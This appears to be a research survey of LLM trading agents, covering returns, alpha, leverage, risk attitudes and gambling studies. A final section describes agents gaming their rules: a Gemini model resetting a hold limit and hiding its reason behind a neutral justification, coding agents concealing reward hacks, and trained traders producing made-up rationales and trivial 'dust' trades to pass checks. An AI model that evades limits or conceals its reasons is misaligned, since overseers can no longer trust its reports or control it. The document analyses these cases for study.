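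Choosing agents by their record did not work either. The correlation between an agent's rank in one period and the next was 0.018, so last month's best agent was no more likely than any other to do well next. Barton and colleagues also split the fleet by strategy style, prompt and user group, and none of these subsets made a reliable profit.

The agents' one consistent habit was chasing recent price moves. In the four hours before a typical entry, the price had moved 1.4% in the direction of the trade. In the four hours after, it moved an average of −0.07%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

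DXRG builds trading agents, so it has little to gain from reporting that they lose money, which makes the results more believable. It has also withdrawn three of its earlier findings, including an apparent edge that turned out to be a timestamp error. But it has more to gain from its conclusion that builders should invest in better harnesses and in training models on records like its own.

### Tests at live prices without real money

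Academic groups have mostly used paper trading, which lets them run many models on the same days at little cost. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. Each model divided one account among 15 US stocks and cash, and another among bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. All 21 made money on stocks, with gains of 1.8% to 6.3%. On Polymarket, 17 lost money, and the worst lost 58%. The results do not include a buy-and-hold return for comparison, so the gains on stocks may only reflect a rising market. The simulation also charged no trading costs. A model's stock return had almost no correlation (0.05) with its score on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's preferences.

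Yu, Li and You also delayed the models' decisions to test whether the models were merely guessing. If a decision responds to current information, acting on it days late should lower returns. Delays cost about 2% on Polymarket, but a two-day delay on stocks very slightly improved returns.

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with buying and holding. It combined four harnesses with five models to make 20 agents, each of which made one decision a day on four assets in August and September 2025. The paper concludes that agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies", but its results contradict this.

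| Asset | Buy and hold | Best agent | Agents that beat buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | +40.8% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | +23.7% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | +5.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.6% | +39.7% | 5 of 20 |

The agents came out ahead in 23 of 80 cases, and 16 of those were on BioMarin, the only asset that fell. An agent that stays out of the market or bets against it will beat a falling stock without any skill at timing trades. The scoring formula also counts every decision to hold as a return of zero, although the instructions define holding as keeping the current position.

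In later benchmarks, returns also depended on the market. *NextFund* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the same harness and the same seven US stocks. All eight lost money in the first quarter of 2026, by 2.9% to 11.9%, and made money in the second, by 0.2% to 12.2%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-Flash lost the most in the first quarter, then ranked third and first in the second. One would expect this pattern if the models differed mainly in how much stock they held.

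*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models trade US stocks and cryptocurrencies for 30 days from April 13, 2026. Of the 23 valid accounts, 21 made money, but buying and holding did too. *LiveOption* (2026) is a benchmark for trading options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Typical returns were negative in every task.

### Does the model or the harness matter more?

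Qian and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more than the model. Part of their evidence is suspect, because one of their four harnesses produced identical returns with all five models, to the hundredth of a percent, on every asset. Either the models' output had no effect on the trades or the results contain an error. In another harness, the choice of model made a large difference. When trading Tesla, GPT-4.1 lost 38.7% and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 21.9%.

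Zhao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running each model in up to five harnesses over the same month, for a total of 23 accounts. Average returns by harness ranged from 1.4% for the one with a long-term memory to 5.8% for the one with a large set of tools. Average returns by model ranged from 2.4% for Grok 4.20 to 4.6% for GPT-5.4. The choice of harness made about twice as much difference as the choice of model, but no harness was best for every model. Each combination had only one account, so luck could have produced much of the spread.

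Li and colleagues show that the choice of model does matter in one way: two models can produce nearly the same market analysis but differ in how readily they trade. In their harness, the model analyses each stock before deciding on trades. The analyses from Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-Flash agreed 92.9% of the time, but their final actions agreed only 36.4% of the time. Kimi chose to hold in 396 of 448 decisions and Qwen in 152.

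Barton and colleagues found no difference in the quality of decisions made by Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models. They replayed 416 recorded situations to the models and scored each choice by how far it fell short of the best result available. The models' average shortfalls were between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points. The test cost $203.61 with Claude and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus.

### Skill or exposure to the market?

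An agent that holds stocks in a rising market will make money whether or not it can pick good ones. Researchers therefore estimate alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent's exposure to the market and to common investing styles would have earned. A reliable estimate requires a long record, so they usually use backtests, which test the agent on past market data. But the model may have memorized what happened in that period during training.

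*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by hiding stock names and dates. When one model could see the ticker of a large Chinese oil company, it called the stock a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more, although it had no information about the company except prices. Given the same prices with the ticker hidden, it declined to trade in all 25 tests. The main experiment ran ten models on large Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026. One model's alpha from choosing stocks was close to zero, and the other nine had negative alphas.

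The newest models appear in a November 2026 backtest, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026). It covered six small and mid-size models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, whose training data runs to June 2026. Every five trading days, each agent chose among 56 large US stocks whose names were hidden. The three test periods were a crash and recovery, a long decline, and a rise.

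| Average return | 2020 | 2022 | January 2 to November 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +16.9% | −5.3% | +7.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

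All six models beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022 because they kept more than half of their money in cash. The same caution lowered their returns in the other two periods. In 2020 they also traded at the wrong times. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

Across 91 runs, including some in which the agents could see real names, Wang found no statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was a loss of 2.3% a year, and the 95% interval ran from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 0.1%. A single run is too short to detect a modest edge, so Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector. A run's average trade beat 54% of these random alternatives, where 50% would mean no skill. Removing the news did not measurably change returns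 in the two models tested, although the agents often cited news as a reason for their trades.

Wang's results also suggest why so many earlier backtests found profits. Wang tested a simple rule that bought stocks after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026 when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date. But many of those headlines came out after the market closed, so the rule was trading on news that had not yet been published. When Wang gave the rule each headline only after publication and had it trade at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade.

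One recent paper-trading account did beat the market, gaining 34.5% from March 11 to August 28, 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4% (Jia, Yu and colleagues, *Inside the Trading Loop*, 2026). Its largest fall from a peak was also bigger than the fund's. The system combines language models with rules that buy stocks whose prices have been rising, but the account ran on "deterministic fallbacks", fixed rules that replaced the models' judgements. The gain is therefore better evidence for the rules than for the models. Wang's trend-following rule also beat the market in 2026 without using a language model.

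## How much risk do the agents take, and what sets it?

Some models take more risk than others under the same prompt, and agents that share a model take more or less risk depending on their user settings. The evidence on settings is more detailed because it comes from thousands of trades in DXRG's DXAP fleet. Agents in that fleet also typically made the mistake of using the same leverage for volatile coins as for calm ones.

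### Models under one prompt

In trial runs before Alpha Arena's first season, Nof1 gave six models identical instructions and saw consistent differences in how they traded. Qwen3-Max took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It also reported the highest confidence, and GPT-5 reported the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely went short. Nof1 published no figures for these patterns, so it is hard to judge how large the differences were.

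Qwen's position sizes match its confidence partly because Nof1's harness tied position size to the confidence score each model reported, a rule meant to discourage constant small trades. A model that habitually reports 0.9 will therefore take larger positions than one that reports 0.6, even if both assess the market the same way. Nof1 found that confidence appeared unrelated to trading performance.

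The planned loss on a trade is the position's notional value times the distance to its stop-loss, so a larger position does not always put more money at risk. Qwen set the narrowest stops of the six agents, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3.1 usually set the widest. A $40,000 position with a 1% stop and an $8,000 position with a 5% stop both lose $400 if the stop fills at its set price. But the larger position costs five times as much in fees and loses five times as much for every percentage point the price jumps past the stop.

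Tests without real money also point to differences between models. *TrustTrade* (2026) describes two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, as strongly risk-averse. They earned less than 4%, and their accounts never fell more than 2.5% from a peak. Qian and colleagues saw the harness's effect vary with the model. One of their harnesses, TradeAgent, was generally volatile but could trade conservatively with some models.

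### Sliders and written instructions

DXAP users set a risk-tolerance slider from 1 to 5 and can also describe a strategy in their own words. Barton and colleagues found that each step up the slider was associated with an increase of 0.425 in the leverage multiple, or about 1.7 between settings 1 and 5. When users named a leverage in their text, agents largely followed it, with a rank correlation of 0.836 between the leverage requested and the leverage used (1 would mean that the two always came in the same order).

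Differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage. These include everything that stayed constant about an agent, such as its sliders, text and prompt template. The choice of language model can account for little of this 60%, because 86 of the 91 agents active on July 22 used the same one. Barton and colleagues overstate the finding when they call leverage "essentially a configuration constant", because the other 40% of the variation occurred between trades by the same agent. But nothing else they measured, including market conditions and recent profits, had a comparable effect on position sizing.

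DXRG did not assign the settings at random, so the 0.425 is a correlation. Users who move the slider to 5 may also write more aggressive strategies, and the figure could include the effect of both. The settings probably have some causal effect, because the software includes them in every call to the model. Measuring that effect would require changing the slider while keeping the strategy text the same.

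The sliders and the written strategy can also conflict. In DX Terminal Pro, DXRG's earlier fleet, agents usually followed the sliders. Agents at the lowest activity setting traded on 1.51% of calls, and insistent strategy text raised that only to 3.95%. In DXAP, the text often overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded far more than their setting called for. A user who picks a cautious setting therefore cannot assume that agents will follow it if the written strategy conflicts with it.

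### The same leverage for calm and volatile coins

To see whether agents adjusted to the market, Barton and colleagues sorted the fleet's 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the coin's price had varied from hour to hour over the day before the trade.

| Group | Hourly volatility | Median chosen leverage | Median notional | Share liquidated | Median return, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
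| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5.0x | $3,500 | 0.7% | −10.6 |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5.0x | $4,000 | 2.2% | −34.3 |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5.0x | $5,000 | 4.6% | −44.5 |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5.0x | $5,140 | 3.9% | −49.0 |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5.0x | $5,405 | 3.6% | −54.9 |
| 6 (most volatile) | 1.75% | 5.0x | $5,000 | 4.3% | −98.2 |

Median leverage was 5.0x in every volatility group, and the correlation between volatility and leverage was −0.001. Positions were somewhat larger in the more volatile coins. A typical one-day move is about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile one. With 5x leverage, those moves change the margin by 7.5% and 43%. An agent that used 5x in the calmest group would need about 0.9x in the most volatile group to keep the daily swing the same.

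Standard methods of position sizing make this kind of adjustment. The survey *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes risk budgets, which limit how much risk each position may add, and the Kelly criterion, which bases size on the trader's estimated edge and its uncertainty. Because those estimates are often wrong, most systems stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. The growth formula μ/σ² cuts leverage more sharply as volatility rises than a rule that keeps the daily swing constant. If two coins have the same expected return and one is 5.7 times as volatile, as in the table's extremes, the formula gives the volatile one about a thirty-second of the leverage.

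Barton and colleagues blame the falling returns in the last column on position sizing. When they applied the same fixed stop and target to every position, results were about equally good in all six groups, so the agents were not choosing worse trades in volatile coins. But if returns are measured against notional value, as DXAP's other trade returns appear to be, leverage cannot explain most of the decline, because a coin that falls 1% costs its holder 1% of notional at any leverage. The median return also fell from −8.5 to −53.6 basis points when liquidated positions were excluded. Badly timed exits are a more likely reason, because they cost more when prices move further.

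The liquidation rates do not follow volatility closely either. They rise sharply over the first three groups, then level off around 4%, although volatility more than doubles between the third group and the sixth.

### Chosen and effective leverage

The position sizes in the table imply more exposure than DXAP's median effective leverage of 0.096. A $5,000 position gives a $10,000 account an effective leverage of 0.5 while it is open, about five times the reported median.

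Barton and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the figures probably measure different things. The table counts each position when it opens, so agents that trade often appear in it many times. Effective leverage describes whole accounts, which may hold little or nothing for much of the day. An account that holds a $5,000 position a fifth of the time has an average effective leverage of 0.1. The dates also differ, since the 0.096 comes from mid-August. That figure was still more than four times the median of 0.022 in DXRG's sample of other Hyperliquid traders.

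Chosen leverage alone is a poor measure of an agent's risk. For example, the Claude account in Alpha Arena also held XRP and Ether just before its Bitcoin trade closed on October 20, 2025.

| | Typical DXAP position | Claude's account |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen leverage | 5x | 20x, 15x and 8x |
| Total notional | About $5,000 | $91,219 |
| Margin in use | About $1,000 | About $5,500 |
| Account value | $10,000 | $12,296 |
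| Effective leverage while open | 0.5 | 7.4 |

Claude's highest chosen leverage was four times the DXAP median, but its exposure relative to account size was about 15 times as high. All three positions were long, so a general fall in crypto prices would have caused losses on all of them. If all three stop-losses had filled at their set prices, the account would have dropped by 37%, to about $7,700. A liquidation of the typical DXAP position would have cost about $1,000, a tenth of the account, because isolated margin protects the rest.

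### Where the liquidations came from

Of the 6,400 DXAP positions, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, and these produced 74% of gross losses. On DXAP's simulated exchange, the price has to move almost 20% against a 5x position before liquidation, and a typical trade lasts about two hours. Most liquidated positions must therefore have used more than the median leverage or stayed open much longer than usual.

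Agents that combined a momentum strategy, which trades in the direction of recent price moves, with the maximum trading-frequency setting accounted for 128 of the liquidations, or 62%. They held about 11% of all positions, which implies that roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% for all other agents. There were 70 of these agents, so a single agent cannot explain the result. When Barton and colleagues compared positions from the same days, the odds of liquidation were still 22 times as high. Momentum agents at lower frequency settings closed 411 positions with no liquidations.

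Barton and colleagues conclude that users chose this risk when they set up their agents. Their conclusion fits the data but does not identify which part of the setup was responsible. A slider for how often to trade does not directly affect how much margin backs each position. Users who wanted the most frequent trading may also have asked for the highest leverage. If so, lowering the frequency slider alone would not have protected them.

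### What did and did not reduce the damage

DXRG tried prompts that required agents to work out, before every trade, how far the price could move without triggering liquidation. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the calls that opened a position, and 5.8% of those positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the other positions.

Stating the distance probably did not cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents planning riskier trades may have been more likely to mention it. They also report that agents chose the same sizes whether or not they stated the distance. If so, the difference in risk came from something other than size, such as the coin or how long the position stayed open. There is no evidence that stating the distance made the agents more careful.

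The fixed 2% stop and 4% target that DXRG tested worked better, though not well enough to make the fleet profitable. They improved results by an average of 39 basis points per position (95% interval 21 to 57). The 205 liquidated positions improved by an average of 717 basis points, and the others by 16.6. Since the stop limits a loss to about 2%, the liquidated positions had originally lost at most about 9% of notional on average, which suggests that they typically used 10x leverage or more.

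The improvement may depend on the market in those weeks. If prices have no tendency to rise or fall, every exit rule earns the same on average before fees, because the recoveries a stop misses offset the losses it avoids. A gain of 39 basis points means losing positions tended to keep losing. A falling market would have caused this because the agents were mostly long, and the same stop could do worse in a rising market. Real stops would also fill at worse prices than the simulated ones.

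The fixed stop also does not adjust for volatility. A 2% move is more than six times the typical hourly move in the calmest group but only slightly larger than the typical hourly move in the most volatile group, where ordinary fluctuations would trigger the stop quickly. However, wider stops made results 69 basis points worse in the most volatile quarter of positions.

About 83% of entries included a stop and a target, but the software did not always place those orders. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. Barton and colleagues recommend a single order that both opens and protects a position, and software that scales leverage to volatility without relying on the model.

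Researchers also tested whether software could spot dangerous orders before they were sent. A statistical model based on 25 facts about each trade flagged the riskiest 10% of orders and caught 57 of the 205 that ended in liquidation. Adding a small language model's internal representation of the order raised the number caught to 71. If a system blocked every flagged order, about 89% of the trades it stopped would not have ended in liquidation.

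### Gambling experiments

Laboratory studies can change one condition at a time and compare the results, which DXRG did not do. The best-known one, *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), tested six older or smaller models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.1 8B, on a simulated slot machine. Each game began with $100 of pretend money. A bet paid out three times its value 30% of the time, so the average bet lost 10%, and the best move was to stop immediately. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose any amount from $5 to $100. Each model played 3,200 games across 32 versions of the prompt.

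Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy when bets were fixed, and between 5% and 72% when the model chose its bets. After a loss, models that chose their bets raised them as a share of their remaining money by an average of 58%. With fixed bets, that share rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk. Lee and colleagues call this pattern "addiction-like" but do not suggest that the models feel cravings.

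Part of the difference is mechanical, since a single $100 bet can end a game, unlike a $10 bet. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second test on three models, with the same maximum bet for both groups. One group always bet the maximum, and the other could bet less. The bankruptcy rate was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher in the group that could bet less.

A further test on LLaMA changed one freedom at a time:

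| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% |
| Model picks a bet of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| Model picks again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model picks again every round, up to $100 | 80% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from choosing a new bet after a loss. The length of the games may matter just as much. With the $70 stake, LLaMA usually quit after its first loss, but when it could choose its bet each round, it played about 16 rounds. Anyone who keeps playing a losing game will eventually go broke, so the experiment partly measures whether a model stops playing.

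In a second game, telling the models to set their own profit target also raised the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. An instruction to maximise the reward had no such effect. Models that set their own target increased it during play in nearly half of their games.

Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1 on similar machines with up to 50 rounds per game. The model played an average of 1.1 rounds when the prompt described a rich player with $10,000 who should preserve wealth, and 37.4 rounds when it described a poor player with $50 who should take calculated risks. Dubedy compares this to people's tendency to take more risk when they are losing. But the prompts also gave the players different goals, so the model may only have been following instructions. The model's reported risk scores did not lead to sensible bets. As the poor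 player, it tended to bet less when it reported more risk, but its scores hardly changed over 50 rounds of results.

Models' answers to questionnaires also change with the role they are assigned. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), GPT came out as moderately aggressive, Gemini as moderate and Llama as more conservative. All three gave riskier answers when the prompt described a young or wealthy investor.

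*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is closer to trading, because its agents have to estimate probabilities and then decide how much to stake. Five models bet on a simulated replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five runs each. For a bet that wins with probability p and pays r times the stake in profit, the Kelly criterion recommends staking a fraction (rp − (1 − p))/r of the available money. If a bet wins half the time and pays 1.2 times the stake in profit, that fraction is 8.3%. If the fraction is negative, the bettor should stake nothing.

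All five models lost money on average, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and 6 of the 25 runs ended with nothing. They lost mainly because their predictions were worse than the bookmakers', but poor staking added to the losses. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion in its reasoning, yet in 9 runs the model placed bets without a principled method, and in 7 it wrote Kelly code but never ran it. In one run, Kimi wrote a correct Kelly function, didn't use it, and accidentally staked 98% of its money on one match. GPT-5.4 did better in one run by concluding that it had no edge and betting pennies for the rest of the season.

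### Do these tests predict trading?

Newer models often decide simple gambles by average payout. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, and raised the sure amount until the model switched to it. A risk-neutral model switches when the sure amount reaches the gamble's average payout. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to this in most situations, while Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. The researchers could not score the later Opus 5.5 because it too often refused to answer.

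Risk neutrality would be dangerous in a leveraged account. The average return rises in proportion to leverage, so an agent that cared only about the average would use maximum leverage whenever it expected a gain. But these models became less neutral as the stakes rose. When the gamble's average payout increased from $10 to $10 million, the share of it that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini would give up for certainty grew from about 5% to 15%, and the share for GPT-5.6 Sol grew from nothing to about 8%. A test with small sums could therefore be a poor guide to how a model would handle a large portfolio. GPT and Gemini also became strongly cautious when the gamble was a choice between two funds for a teachers' pension. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that lottery choices may not predict what an agent does.

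Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether lottery choices and personality surveys predict how risky a model's advice is. They gave 54 models both, along with dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to change careers. Among the 29 models that answered consistently enough to analyse, lottery choices did not predict how risky the advice was, but survey answers did, including answers about how likely the model would be to take a skydiving class. Each extra point on the seven-point survey was associated with a five-percentage-point rise in how often the model recommended the riskier option.

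In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models fly a simulated drone, sort emergency patients by urgency and, closer to trading, allocate an investment portfolio. In each task, the model first rated the danger and then chose how boldly to act. Five of the six kept almost the same ranking from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. Grok 4 also traded in Alpha Arena's first season, where it lost about half its money in 17 days. Losing that much so quickly requires large exposure, so its caution in the portfolio task did not carry over to the arena.

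None of these experiments tested the same model both in the laboratory and in a trading account. The DXAP record offers one indirect check on the slot-machine results. If the DXAP agents had chased losses as Lee and colleagues' models did, their position sizes should have changed noticeably after bad trades. Barton and colleagues found that recent profits and losses influenced position sizes much less than the users' settings did. The DXAP agents used a newer model and a different harness from those in the slot-machine experiments, so loss-chasing could still appear elsewhere, particularly where the prompt lets the model choose the size of each trade.

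## Do the agents game their rules and goals?

The public record contains one clear case of a trading agent getting around a rule, two studies in which models learned a shortcut during training, and very many cases where agents invented rules. People call all of these reward hacking, but the term properly means scoring well on the stated measure, or obeying the letter of a rule, while defeating its purpose. An organiser can close a loophole or replace a bad score, but neither helps when an agent has misread its instructions.

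### The limit on holding

While developing Alpha Arena, Nof1 tested a variant of its harness that showed the agent its own past actions and limited it to three holds in a row. The agent also had a set_trading_plan command and a one-line "think" field for its reasons. The test model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which competed in Season 1.

When the model reached the limit on consecutive holds, its internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. It then issued set_trading_plan, which reset the count, and wrote a neutral sentence in the think field to justify the change of plan before going back to holding. Nof1 wrote that the model "complied with the letter but not the intent" of the limit.

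The case shows that a general-purpose model can find a loophole in a trading rule without being trained to trade. It also shows that an agent's displayed explanation can leave out the reason that appears in its internal reasoning, since the think field alone made the decision look like an ordinary change of plan.

This case does not show how often this happens, because Nof1 published neither a transcript nor the number of runs. Nof1 also left out the exact wording of the limit. If the prompt only ruled out a fourth consecutive hold, the model may have treated a plan change as a permitted move. A one-line field will always omit most of the reasoning, but this case looks like concealment because the field omitted the actual cause of the plan change.

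The rule itself was questionable, because a cap on holding pushes an agent with no good trade to do something, and overtrading was already a problem in Nof1's early runs. Evading the rule may even have saved money. Nof1 reported no test to separate evasion from misunderstanding. It could replay the situation many times and tell half of the agents that changing a plan does not reset the count. Agents that had misunderstood the rule would then stop, while agents that were evading it would look for another way around it.

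Reading the internal reasoning exposed the manoeuvre in this case, but it will not always do so. In the coding experiments of *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), agents submitted code containing a reward hack while their reasoning omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate. The model could recognise the same tricks as reward hacks but rationalised them when evaluating its own work.

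There is little other evidence of trading agents evading rules. Barton and colleagues examined 131 exits from DXAP positions with a preset stop and target, and found none in which the agent had abandoned its plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its own exit plans more often than the other models in Nof1's trial runs, but Nof1 allowed agents to close positions early. No published data show whether agents in Season 1.5's Max Leverage mode got around the compulsory leverage by keeping their positions tiny.

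### Ranking by return

An arena that ranks agents by return rewards volatility even if no agent breaks a rule. Suppose eight agents have no edge, so each has an average return of zero. If all eight are equally volatile, each finishes first 12.5% of the time. If seven have a volatility of 10% over the season and the eighth has 50%, the best of the seven typically gains about 13.5%. That gain is only 0.27 standard deviations above the eighth agent's average, so the eighth agent finishes first about 39% of the time.

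| Entrants, none with an edge | Chance that each 10% entrant wins | Chance that each 50% entrant wins |
|---|---|---|
| Eight at 10% volatility | 12.5% | – |
| Seven at 10%, one at 50% | 8.7% | 39% |
| One at 10%, seven at 50% | 1% | 14% |
| Eight at 50% | – | 12.5% |

The volatile entrant also finishes last 39% of the time, but that carries no penalty when only first place counts. If the other seven raise their volatility to match, each entrant's chance of winning returns to 12.5%, with everyone taking five times the original risk. An entrant that stays cautious while the others do this almost never wins.

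These figures assume that returns follow a symmetric bell curve. If we include the drag that volatility puts on compounded returns, the entrant with 50% volatility wins about 31% of the time, still far more often than any rival, and comes last about 49% of the time. These volatilities are realistic for a contest like Season 1. At Bitcoin's 2025 volatility, an unleveraged holding varies by about 9% over 17 days, so effective leverage of between five and six would raise that to 50%.

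The ranking can affect the result even if the agents do not know about it. In Season 1, Nof1 told them only to maximise profit, but the ranking still made it more likely that the winner would be an agent that happened to take large risks. An agent that knows its rank has a reason to take those risks deliberately, especially when it is far behind, because falling from fifth to eighth does not matter if only first place counts.

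Season 1.5's Situational Awareness mode created this incentive by showing agents their rank and making first place the goal. An agent that gambled there would have been following its instructions, so the fault would lie with the goal. An undated leaderboard published by Aigazine shows Grok 4.20 returning 34.59% in this mode, 3.66% in Monk Mode, 1.93% in Max Leverage and 0.48% in New Baseline. The Monk Mode and New Baseline returns match Grok's balances from about December 12, so the leaderboard, including the $13,459 total that Sina gives as the season's result, probably dates from about nine days after scoring ended.

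Grok may have made its much larger gain because the ranking encouraged it to take more risk, but it may also have been lucky. If all eight accounts in the mode had a volatility of 35% and no edge, the best of them would gain at least 35% about three times in four. Larger positions relative to account size, particularly among agents that had fallen behind, would be better evidence that the ranking encouraged risk-taking. The published summaries give returns and trade counts but not effective leverage, though somebody could still reconstruct the position sizes because the trades are on a public blockchain. Lu and Wang left the mode out of *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, another write-up of Lu's science-fair project, because they considered it irrelevant to the agents' financial performance.

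Even then, each model had only one account in the mode, and DXRG's experience shows how much results can differ by chance. Barton and colleagues found a spread of about $3,500 between identical prompt templates, though they do not give the number of agents or days behind that figure. In another test, they ran identical agents 15 minutes apart, and one pair finished at −$88 and +$21. Grok's account with ranks finished between $3,100 and $3,400 ahead of its other three, which is no larger than the spread between the identical templates.

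No published study appears to have run the same trading agents repeatedly with and without a visible ranking. Researchers could do this without real money by giving each model a dozen paper accounts with the ranking and a dozen without it, over the same weeks, and comparing effective leverage.

A different score would remove some of the reward for volatility. Wang recommends that people who fund agents ask for alpha and the share of the account in stocks, as well as the return. In Wang's backtests, a single run lasting a full year was not enough to distinguish most models, so a two-week ranking is very weak evidence of which agent is better.

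### Training a model on profit

In Alpha Arena, a badly chosen score could influence the agents only through the prompt, whereas in reinforcement learning the score changes the model itself. The two studies below used reinforcement learning, though not with real money. Both sample several answers to one prompt, score them, and adjust the model to make the above-average answers more likely.

In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to pick Chinese stocks from daily news summaries. Most of the researchers work at the AI company StepFun or its affiliate FinStep. They trained one version only on profit, measured as its stocks' return over the next ten days minus the market's return and trading costs. They also rewarded two other versions for sound reasoning. A second language model, Doubao-seed-1.8, judged whether the facts supported the reasoning, and whether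 the facts and the reasoning each supported the decision. The training data ran from July 2024 to June 2025, and the backtest covered the following four months.

| Training reward | Return, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Hallucination rate, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.6% | 0.019 | 16.9% | 0.069 |
| Profit only | 37.6% | 0.225 | 12.6% | 0.141 |
| Profit plus a bonus for reasoning | 39.4% | 0.004 | 11.4% | 0.092 |
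| Profit scaled by reasoning | 37.8% | 0.001 | 15.3% | 0.080 |

Training on profit alone raised returns in China by five percentage points, but it also raised the hallucination rate almost twelvefold. The judge's score for reasoning fell from 0.897 to 0.437 on a scale of 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model learned to favour stocks that had done well during training and made up justifications for them. The lower US return is consistent with this, since knowing which Chinese stocks had done well would not help there.

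It is less clear whether this counts as gaming. The reward depended only on profit, not on accurate explanations, so the explanations could get worse without the model exploiting anything. The model also did what it was rewarded for, at least in China. The result matters most to people who rely on an agent's written reasons to supervise it, because training on profit can raise returns while making those reasons less reliable.

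Adding a reward for reasoning fixed the model's explanations in China but did not improve its trading in the US. All three trained versions earned less there than the original model, although the best version's shortfall could be due to chance. The reasoning scores of the two versions trained on the judge's rewards are also hard to interpret, because the same judge gave those scores. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset point and leave open whether longer training would teach the model to fool the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies how to predict such weaknesses in language-model judges before training starts.

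Another test in *Trade-R1* is a more direct example of a reward that invites gaming. The researchers multiplied profit by the reasoning score, so better reasoning increased both the reward for a winning trade and the penalty for a losing one. A 5% loss counted as −4.5 with a reasoning score of 0.9, but only −1.5 with a score of 0.3. A model trained this way scored 0.711 for reasoning on trades that made money and 0.578 on trades that lost.

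Sun and colleagues interpret the gap as penalty evasion, but the model writes its reasons before the trade's outcome is known. It could have learned to recognise situations that usually end in losses, or trades with weak reasoning may lose more often. Sun and colleagues replaced the formula with one that multiplies gains by 0.5 + s and losses by 2 − s, where s is the reasoning score, so a higher score always improves the reward. With the new formula, the reasoning score on losing trades was 0.966, which suggests that the earlier formula caused at least part of the gap.

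*Towards Smarter Trading* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, describes a simpler shortcut. Li trained small models to trade US stocks in two stages. The first stage rewarded correct formatting, suitable length, factual grounding and obedience to trading rules, and the second also rewarded profit. In early runs, the models' purchases shrank to trivial amounts. A tiny purchase of a valid stock passed every check and risked almost nothing.

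In Li's final reward, before trade size is taken into account, a legal purchase earns 0.34 points for following the rules, while holding earns 0.32. A purchase too small to matter therefore scored slightly better than doing nothing. Li called such purchases "dust" trades and added a penalty of 0.5 to 0.8 points for any purchase below 2% of the account. The penalty shrinks as the purchase grows, so that when all the sampled answers are dust trades, training still favours the largest.

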